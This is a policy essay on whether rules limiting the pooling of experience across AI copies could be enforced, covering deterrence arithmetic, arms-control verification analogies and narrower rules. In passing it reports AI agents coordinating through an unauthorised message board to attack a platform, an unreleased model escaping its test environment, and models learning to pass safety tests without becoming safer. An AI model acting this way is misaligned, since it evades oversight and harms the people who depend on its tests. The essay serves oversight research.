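Defaults have clearer effects. If 5% of users change a setting, a company that trains by default gets data from 95% of users, while one that requires them to opt in gets data from 5%. The first company has nineteen times as many contributors, even though users have the same right to choose under both policies. But a refusal already recorded can survive a change of policy, as it did when GitHub honoured users' earlier refusals.

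All of these rules permit some pooling that a limit on capability would forbid. Privacy law often allows pooling if users consent, however much the model learns from them. Competition law restricts pooling between rivals, so it would be unlikely to stop a dentist, a shipyard and a tax office from sharing everything their AI copies had learned, although human-bounded AI is meant to prevent that breadth of experience.

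Violations of a ban on pooling might also draw fewer complaints. Renters sued RealPage because they believed they had paid too much, but a customer whose AI improves by learning from strangers' work has no obvious loss to sue over.

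## Would a ban hold among rival companies and states?

A ban on pooling experience would probably hold better within one country than between rival ones, because a government can inspect companies and fine those that cheat, but no court can force a great power to pay a fine. A state that showed foreign inspectors enough to prove its compliance might also show them how to build its best models.

### When does cheating pay?

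A developer that cares only about money will obey the ban if

p · F > G

A fine deters cheating only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. Suppose secret pooling would earn a developer $500 million and the chance of detection is 20%. The fine would then have to exceed $2.5 billion. The EU AI Act caps fines for large developers of general-purpose models at 3% of annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is $300 million, which is less than the gain. The maximum fine would deter this developer only if the chance of detection were above one in three.

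These figures are invented, but 20% isn't too pessimistic. The inspector who replayed 20 of 1,000 training intervals had an 18% chance of catching a small hidden addition. At 18%, the penalty would have to exceed $2.8 billion.

A court could also order the developer to delete the pooled model. If that wiped out the whole $500 million gain, a $1.5 billion fine would deter cheating once the chance of detection passed 25%. But the developer might keep some of the gain, because the model could already have brought in customers.

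Customers could add to the penalty by leaving. If their departure cost the developer $1 billion in profit, the total would reach $2.5 billion, the break-even point at 20%. Customers whose trade secrets had ended up in a shared model would have good reason to leave, but those who had only noticed the product improving might stay.

Personal liability puts the penalty on the people who make the decision. For a manager who expects a $5 million bonus from the scheme and faces the same 20% risk, the scheme is a bad bet only if the penalty is worse than losing $25 million. Few managers could pay a fine that large, but many would consider a prison sentence worse than losing that much. A ban could require a yearly sworn certificate, as the RealPage judgment does.

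Repeated dealings alone add little deterrence. If a developer gains $500 million a year by cheating and has a 20% chance of being caught each year, it will cheat for five years on average. By then it will have gained $2.5 billion, so the fine still has to exceed that amount. Repeated dealings deter more when a developer caught cheating also loses something it needs in future years, such as a licence to operate or the right to buy advanced chips.

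Fines stop deterring violations when the gain from breaking the ban is large enough. If pooling were worth $10 billion because it made one developer the market leader, the fine would have to exceed $50 billion at a 20% chance of detection, which is the developer's entire turnover. A start-up would go bankrupt long before it paid that much. When the gain is this large, a regulator has to raise the chance of detection.

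### Agreements between states

When a state breaks an agreement, the other side can end the deal or retaliate, for instance by building up its own forces. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, work out when that threat is enough. In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. A deal can hold if

δ · [λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ δ · λ · (W − V) − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. Success is worth W to the cheat, compared with V if the other state catches and punishes it. On the left, τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the two sides' total gain from keeping the deal rather than letting it collapse. It replaces the fine, because a cheat can lose at most its share of that gain. The factor δ discounts later periods.

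Suppose λ is 10%, S is 20, W − V is 60 and k is 1, and ignore δ. The temptation is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. The deal holds if 20 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) is at least 5, which requires a detection chance τ of about 17%. If cheating succeeds twice as fast and nothing else changes, the required chance rises to 44%.

Pooling is a difficult case for this model because it can succeed quickly. A developer can merge overnight what its copies have learned, while a nuclear weapon takes years. The model also assumes that everyone learns of a successful attempt, which is why λ appears on the left. But a state whose developers had pooled successfully would only have better AI, which it could attribute to better chips or cleverer researchers. If only monitoring can expose cheating, even after it succeeds, the required chance in the first example rises from 17% to 25%.

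Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring did no other harm, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because inspectors could look more closely. But inspectors also see other secrets, so an agreement needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

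Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War, even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its army and air force, partly because they would have shown how depleted its stocks were. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without entering a base.

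Inspectors can sometimes verify a ban without learning everything about what they inspect. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept the proposal either. The 1987 treaty instead relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. The sealed rooms that researchers propose for AI inspections follow the same principle, since they let out only a pass or fail result.

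A leak would be more serious with AI than with missiles, however, because an inspector can't walk out with a missile, while anyone who copied a model's weights could run the model the same day. A neutral inspectorate would help only if both sides believed that neither had infiltrated it, and the United States reportedly used the UN inspectorate in Iraq to gather its own intelligence.

Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that no meaningful agreement is possible because the United States wants stability and its rivals want to upset the existing order. Coe and Vaynman answer that a state's aims don't matter if the other side can detect cheating at once and respond. The missile treaty supports them, since the two superpowers signed it despite their opposing aims. But Trachtenberg's argument is partly persuasive for a ban on pooling, because a state that was behind in AI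 might refuse any limit that kept it behind.

#### Forbidden work that looks like permitted work

A limit is also harder to check when a forbidden activity closely resembles a permitted one. In 1964, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s, its long-range missiles were in hardened silos, while its space rockets flew from large, well-known centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

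How widely people use a technology also affects whether a ban on it holds. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside the plant. States accept this partly because nuclear plants are few and stand apart from most other military and industrial work, so inspectors learn little about anything else. Anti-satellite weapons were harder to limit. Almost any manoeuvrable spacecraft could ram a satellite, and the Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspecting spacecraft closely enough to settle such disputes would have exposed other military and commercial secrets, and the talks failed.

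Pooling experience among AI copies resembles the anti-satellite case. Training on licensed textbooks and training on customers' sessions use the same chips and software, and a developer can switch from one to the other by changing which files the training program reads. Banks, hospitals and armies also use AI, so an inspector tracing what a copy learned back to its source might have to read their work.

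States could make cheating easier to see by adopting a broader ban. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, so that no one had to distinguish a civilian lorry from a military one, but this would have eliminated the civilian motor industry. Banning every kind of learning after release would similarly remove the need to distinguish permitted learning from prohibited learning, but it would also rule out all local learning.

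All these cases involve military rivals. A domestic regulator is in an easier position because it doesn't compete with the companies it inspects and can punish staff who leak secrets.

### Competition between countries, and reasons for restraint

A government that banned pooling would worry about countries that allowed it. Sutskever told Patel that countries will have different rules for AIs that learn on the job, and that countries with "friendlier rules" will grow faster. He gave no figures and was speaking about deploying such AIs in general, but friendlier rules could include permission to pool.

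A ban that slowed American models by a year could use up their whole lead over Chinese ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). A large market has some protection because it can refuse to admit pooled models, wherever their developers are based. That would keep the models from local customers, but it wouldn't stop foreign companies from using them to make cheaper goods or foreign armies from using them.

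A ban is easier to keep when few companies have to comply, and Patel counts fewer than five prominent AI models. If each developer has an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them do is 66% for four developers and 12% for twenty. The largest models also need data centres with thousands of advanced chips, which a government can find and inspect. Inspections wouldn't help much against shared notes, though, because these need hardly any additional computing power.

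Developers also fear accidents. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* described the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. The agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, so this fear is more closely related to pooling than most worries about AI. But a developer could respond by keeping agents apart during tests while still retraining its models on everyone's sessions. It might even want more pooling, so that every copy learned from the accident.

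Business customers are a more dependable source of pressure, because many already insist that developers keep their data separate. But their concern is confidentiality, and a company that objects to sharing its own work may still be happy to buy a model that has learned from other people's.

Competitors can't simply agree to stop pooling what their AI copies learn. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from jointly holding back their products, even if their motives are good.

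### Openly released models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it privately. Ten thousand engineers could each train an adapter on their own work and post it online for others to merge. They could also exchange text files of tips for their agents to read. No company would hold the logs, and a regulator would have to find ten thousand small operators instead of one large one.

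The regulator could still require websites to take down adapters trained on other people's sessions, and act against anyone who sold a merged model. Private exchanges would be almost impossible to stop, but they would be slower and patchier than an automatic nightly merge across millions of copies, since volunteers share only what they choose to. A ban could therefore limit the largest pools without ending the practice. Commercial developers would probably complain that they had to obey a rule their free competitors could ignore.

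### Restraint in late 2026

AI developers sometimes slow down voluntarily. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin the main training of its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could improve security and alignment first. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

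The company's shares closed up 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, but it counts against the idea that any sign of restraint must hurt a developer.

Outsiders have trouble telling how much Anthropic gave up. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether the company might just have reached a natural gap between training runs, and another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. A promise to stop pooling copies' experience would be even harder to assess from outside, because the company would keep training models and only the source of the data would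 change. Anthropic's delay also didn't stop its existing models from learning from use.

Anthropic has committed to less on its own than it proposes for everyone. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. We would expect this difference if competition limits how far a company will go alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while it calls for caution. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

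A general slowdown lets the leader keep its lead, but a ban on pooling would set the leader back most, because it has the most users to learn from. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's September proposal, according to Karpf, but their welcome is weak evidence of whether they would accept a ban on pooling.

In August, OpenAI halted some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also cited early evidence that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The pause shows that a developer can stop expensive work quickly when it sees a danger, but a ban on pooling would have to last for years, including long periods when nothing had gone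 wrong.

Altman has also discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement may be difficult. OpenAI's latest proposal comes closer to human-bounded AI. It calls for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with the limits rising as safeguards improve (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and says it weakened its own competitive position when it paused training and evaluating its most capable models. It hasn't said where the first limit would lie. One measure it suggests is how well a model predicts text, but testing a single copy this way would miss whatever the copies had stored in shared notes.

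#### Inspectors inside companies

Evaluators working inside AI companies could help a ban more than any of these pauses, because evaluators raise the chance of detection. If they raised it from 20% to 40% in the first example, the necessary penalty would fall from $2.5 billion to $1.25 billion, and a 3% fine would be enough.

Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who are supposed to have the same kind of access as employees and to report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. ABC News reports that, in a separate review, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. So a developer will sometimes show outsiders sensitive material and let them publish a conclusion. But Anthropic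 invited these researchers, and a company that was secretly pooling its AI copies' experience might not invite any.

Congress could make access compulsory. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. The evaluators would be well placed to check a rule on pooling, but such a rule would have to exist, and they would need access to training data and memory logs.

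Amodei also wants any federal law to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with it. Such lawsuits would add little to the penalty for pooling, because pooling rarely leaves an obvious victim.

#### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026, the United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei welcomed. At a further meeting in November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The hotline doesn't limit what either country builds, but it fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, since a country can report an accident without letting anyone inspect its data centres.

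An agreement on pooling would need much more access than that, and the tools for granting it safely don't exist yet. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that any centralised American AI project include a programme to develop these tools, with international collaboration on standards. Until they work, each government would have to rely largely on spies and defectors to learn whether the other's models were pooling.

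## Would a narrower rule be easier to keep?

Under a full ban, an inspector has to find out whose session a lesson came from, which is often impossible. A narrower rule can limit something easier to observe, such as the date of a release or the age of a log file. Five such rules seem worth comparing: pooling only through declared and tested releases, a minimum interval between releases, local learning with exceptions for safety fixes, a minimum age for pooled data, and a cap on how many copies may feed one model. Most would still let a model gain far more experience than any person.

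### Declared and tested releases

Under this rule, a developer could pool as much experience as it liked, but only in versions it had announced and tested first. An inspector would check that the weights in use match the tested ones and that shared notes don't change between releases. The developer would keep nearly all the benefit of pooling.

Tests can miss a lot of what an update changes. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) had developers commit to an update's intended scope, such as medical questions, before training. They then compared the old and new versions' answers to the same questions and counted every change outside that scope as leakage. Training the model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 medical questions changed 22.1% of its medical answers and 9.9% of its other answers. Rerunning the old model with its requests grouped differently changed only 0.7%. Accuracy outside medicine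 rose by 1.1 percentage points, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown nothing wrong, even though 7.7% of the non-medical answers had switched between right and wrong.

Usama and Qadir reduced the leakage to 1.4% by also training the new version to match the old one's answers on a sample of other questions. A few hundred comparisons were then enough to certify that leakage was below 5%. This works for multiple-choice questions and similar decisions. In open-ended chat, grouping the requests differently changed the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's answers, and no update passed certification.

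A developer could weaken the rule by declaring a very broad scope. If the scope covers every question, leakage is zero by definition, so Usama and Qadir report what share of questions each scope covers. For human-bounded AI, the larger problem is that a certificate shows where a model's answers changed but not whose experience changed them, so a model that had learned medicine from 100,000 clinics could pass.

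Frequent releases also make it more likely that a faulty version will be released. Suppose one version in 100 has a serious fault and the tests miss one fault in ten. The chance of releasing at least one faulty version in a year is then 0.4% with four releases a year and 83% with a release every five hours.

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, show how to keep this risk from building up. They freeze each proposed version, test it on newly simulated data, and make the tests stricter over time. If δ is the total risk they will accept, update number r gets a share of

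δᵣ = 6δ/(π²r²)

These shares add up to δ no matter how many updates follow. In one experiment, an AI system decided whether the body absorbs two drug products equally well, and was supposed to wrongly declare them equivalent at most 5% of the time. When Sun and colleagues reused one fixed set of test cases, a version above that limit passed in 20% of runs. No such version passed when they used fresh data and the shrinking shares. The method requires the system's memory to stay frozen while a version is in use. It also needs simulated cases that resemble real ones, which would be much harder to produce for a general chatbot.

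### A minimum interval between releases

An interval is the easiest of the five rules to check. An inspector can compare hashes of the served weights from day to day, and an outsider can watch for changes by sending the same short prompt every hour.

But slower pooling is not bounded pooling. Suppose 100,000 copies each do a full-time job of 2,000 hours a year. In one quarter, each copy works 500 hours, so together they work

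100,000 × 500 = 50 million hours

That is 25,000 years of work, or 625 forty-year careers, and a quarterly release can absorb all of it.

| Time between releases | Years of work in each release | Careers in each release | Careers absorbed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hours | 57 | 1.4 | 2,500 |
| One month | 8,333 | 208 | 2,500 |
| One quarter | 25,000 | 625 | 2,500 |
| One year | 100,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

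A longer interval between releases puts more experience into each one and leaves the yearly total unchanged. Together, the copies complete a career's worth of work every three and a half hours on average, so with any interval long enough to matter, each release would contain more than a career's worth of experience.

An interval gives testers more time, but it would nearly end live training like Cursor's. That training needs sessions with the current version, and Cursor reports that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of its Tab model and collect the data for the next step. Under a quarterly rule, Cursor could take only four such steps a year. It could still retrain on stored logs, although Jackson and colleagues warn that doing so is more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps.

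Forecasts for a related rule suggest how much delay an interval might cause. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before new models are used in AI research. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland assumes that the rule covers every small improvement from January 2027.

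Even short delays hurt a company's competitive position when it acts alone. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because its American rivals are so close.

A developer could get around a quarterly interval by running 13 models on staggered schedules, releasing one each week and sending users to the newest. It could also put new lessons in prompts and shared notes between releases. The rule would therefore have to cover the whole service, including every file the copies read.

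### Local learning with exceptions for safety fixes

The narrower rule closest to a full ban would let each customer's copies learn from that customer's work, but allow only safety fixes to cross to other customers. An inspector would check the list of fixes, who wrote and read each note, and which sessions trained each adapter. The developer would keep the gains from learning about each customer but could no longer use pooled experience to give new customers a head start.

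The exception for safety fixes is the rule's most obvious loophole. A coding model that makes fewer mistakes writes more secure software, so a developer could describe almost any improvement to it as a safety fix. The rule could require developers to name the specific fault and the person who approved the fix, and to make the narrowest change that works, such as adding a line to the system prompt.

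Training a model to fix one behavior can change others. In one test, Usama and Qadir taught the Qwen model a single office rule, to file science and technology news under business. The update changed 21.8% of its answers to questions unrelated to sorting news and lowered its accuracy on those questions by 10.5 percentage points. The model had partly learned to prefer the answer lettered C. Shuffling the answer options during training reduced the share of unrelated answers that changed to 7.9%, and training the model to match its old answers reduced it further.

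Local learning also gives inspectors many more systems to examine. Wilf-Townsend expects that regulators may want to look at individual users' versions if those versions differ in important ways, but notes that continuous monitoring would raise privacy concerns. The alternative is to regulate which kinds of change a developer lets its models make, so that an inspector examines one learning system instead of every version it produces.

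Like a full ban, the narrower rule keeps an AI within human limits only if each learner is small, so a large retail chain could not count as one customer.

### Older data or fewer copies

A minimum age for pooled data, like the 12 months in the RealPage settlement, only postpones pooling. After the first year, 100,000 copies would still add 2,500 careers' worth of experience a year. The delay gives the developer time to find poisoned sessions and customers time to withdraw their data before training. The developer loses live training and any lesson that goes out of date within a year, but still gains most of the skills that stay useful for longer.

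An inspector could check that the training files were old enough by comparing them with hashes that the developer had to submit when it recorded each session. But the developer could still use yesterday's sessions to decide which year-old sessions to train on. If customers had started asking about a new tax form, for example, the developer could pick the old sessions most similar to those questions. Every training file would be old enough, but recent experience would have influenced which files were chosen.

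A cap on the number of contributing copies does limit how fast experience accumulates. If K copies feed a model for Y years, each at 2,000 hours a year, the model stays within one forty-year career as long as

K × Y ≤ 40

Forty copies reach that limit in one year, and 1,000 copies reach it in about two weeks, so a cap on copies also needs a time limit. A copy that works around the clock, for 8,760 hours a year, uses up the limit more than four times as fast.

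The inspector would count the copies whose sessions appear in the training data. A developer could comply by searching the records of all 100,000 copies and training on the 40 most instructive, which might include most of the fleet's valuable rare events. To prevent this, the rule would have to require the developer to choose the contributing copies before they started work, ideally at random. It would also have to ban merging models that were each trained on a different 40 copies.

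### Capping the total

Only a cap on total pooled experience directly applies the human limit, but it is the hardest to measure. Hours are a poor unit because experience repeats and because an AI copy can do in an hour what takes a person a day.

Counting text is more precise but no more satisfactory. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute through every working hour of a forty-year career would hear 720 million words, or roughly a billion tokens. Cursor collects billions of tokens for each update, which is more than a career's worth of language every five hours. But many of those tokens may be routine code, and people also learn from what they see and do. A developer could also condense a thousand sessions into one page and count only the page. To stop this, an inspector would have to trace every summary back to its sources, which also makes a full ban hard to check.

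Computation is easier to measure than experience. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (2026) proposes a hard cap on the total computation used for AI research and development, with a cap on each training run to make evasion harder. A similar limit on the computation used for updates could substitute for a limit on experience. It would become less effective as developers found ways to make models learn more from the same computation, and it would do almost nothing to stop copies from sharing notes.

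Any cap would also have to start counting at release, because by then a large language model has already been trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

### Limits on drift

Other proposals try to keep a changing model close to the one that evaluators approved. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative listed four and said that none was fully developed.

One is a drift bound, which requires a new evaluation when a model moves too far from its tested state. Usama and Qadir have since worked out a version of this. If ℓₜ is the share of all answers that update t changes outside its declared scope, then after T updates the share that has changed outside every declared scope is at most

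ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

After four ordinary updates to the Qwen model, 19.0% of answers had changed in this way. With training to match the old answers, 4.3% had. Adding up the limits for each update is little use if updates are frequent. At 5% per update, the total reaches 100% after 20 updates, which takes a little over four days at Cursor's pace. Comparing the latest version directly with the approved one gives a tighter limit. In the same four-update test, the certified limits added up to 12.0%, while a direct comparison gave 5.2%.

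The Oxford initiative also suggests detailed logs of what a model learned from use. Logs would help investigators after an accident, but *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves that if two runs can leave identical records even though only one has strayed from its goal, no monitor that sees only the records can judge both correctly. An inspector would need some other evidence, such as a person's judgement of a sample of the work.

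It also suggests separating the stable parts of a model, which would hold its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. Current models have no such division. The initiative hopes researchers will learn to identify the features inside a model that make it refuse harmful requests, and then check after each update that they still work. In January it said the tools for this did not yet exist.

Continuous certification would replace a single approval with constant monitoring, though not every test would need to be repeated. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, combines scheduled reviews, monitoring, planned attempts to make the system fail, and reassessment after particular events. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends targeted tests for minor changes to robots and a renewed evaluation when their core behaviour changes. But a model that learns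 from everything it encounters could also learn from its tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that the model might get better at passing them without becoming safer.

Existing law also handles gradual learning poorly. The EU AI Act exempts changes that a provider planned in advance, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds it unclear whether slow drift through accumulated memories can count as a series of planned changes. The paper suggests research into periodic reassessment as an alternative to full recertification.

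All four proposals could make pooling safer, but none limits how much a model learns. A model could learn from 2,500 careers' worth of experience a year and still refuse the same requests as before.

### Should regulators wait?

Patel argues that governments should not settle on safety rules yet. Most current proposals assume that a developer trains a model, tests it and then releases it, and this sequence will mean little if the model changes every day. Nobody knows what AI will look like in a year, so a law passed now could entrench what he calls "an archaic and potentially counterproductive approach". If a government does want to evaluate developers, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections to a single check before release.

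Periodic inspections suit a changing model better than one early test, but they leave long gaps. With a new version every five hours, a monthly inspector who tested only the current model would see about one version in 146, and a quarterly inspector about one in 438. To check the versions in between, the inspector would need stored copies of them, or at least their hashes and training records.

The main reply to Patel is that pooling will be hard to undo once products depend on it. Developers don't know how to reliably remove a lesson from a model's weights. If 100,000 copies pooled their work for two years before a ban began, the model would hold 5,000 careers' worth of experience. A government could let developers keep such models, which would protect the leader's advantage, or make them go back to older versions, which would leave every customer with a worse product. Patel's predictions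 of widening leads and customer lock-in support this reply.

Governments also move slowly, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Wilf-Townsend wants policymakers to consider learning models now, because assuming that AI won't improve has repeatedly proved unwise in recent years.

Patel's objection is strong against detailed limits, such as a fixed number of copies or a legal definition of a release, but much weaker against a requirement to record whose sessions contributed to each version. Such records would be useful under any of the rules here, and nobody could reconstruct them years later. A government could require them now, set the limits once it knew how the models learned, and give those limits an expiry date.

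The scores below are rough judgements, and they assume that inspectors can enter the company.

| Rule | Clarity | Checkability | Commercial cost | Keeps AI within individual human limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban on pooling | Medium | Low | High | Yes, if each learner is small |
| Declared and tested releases | Medium | High for weights, medium for notes | Low | No |
| Minimum interval between releases | High | High for weights, medium for notes | Medium; high for live training | No |
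| Local learning, except safety fixes | Medium | Medium | High for developers with many small customers | Only if each learner is small and the fixes are narrow |
| Minimum age for pooled data | High | Medium | Medium; high for live training | No |
| Cap on contributing copies | Medium | Medium | High if the cap is low | Only for a limited time |
| Cap on total pooled experience | Low | Low | Very high | Yes, if someone can measure it |
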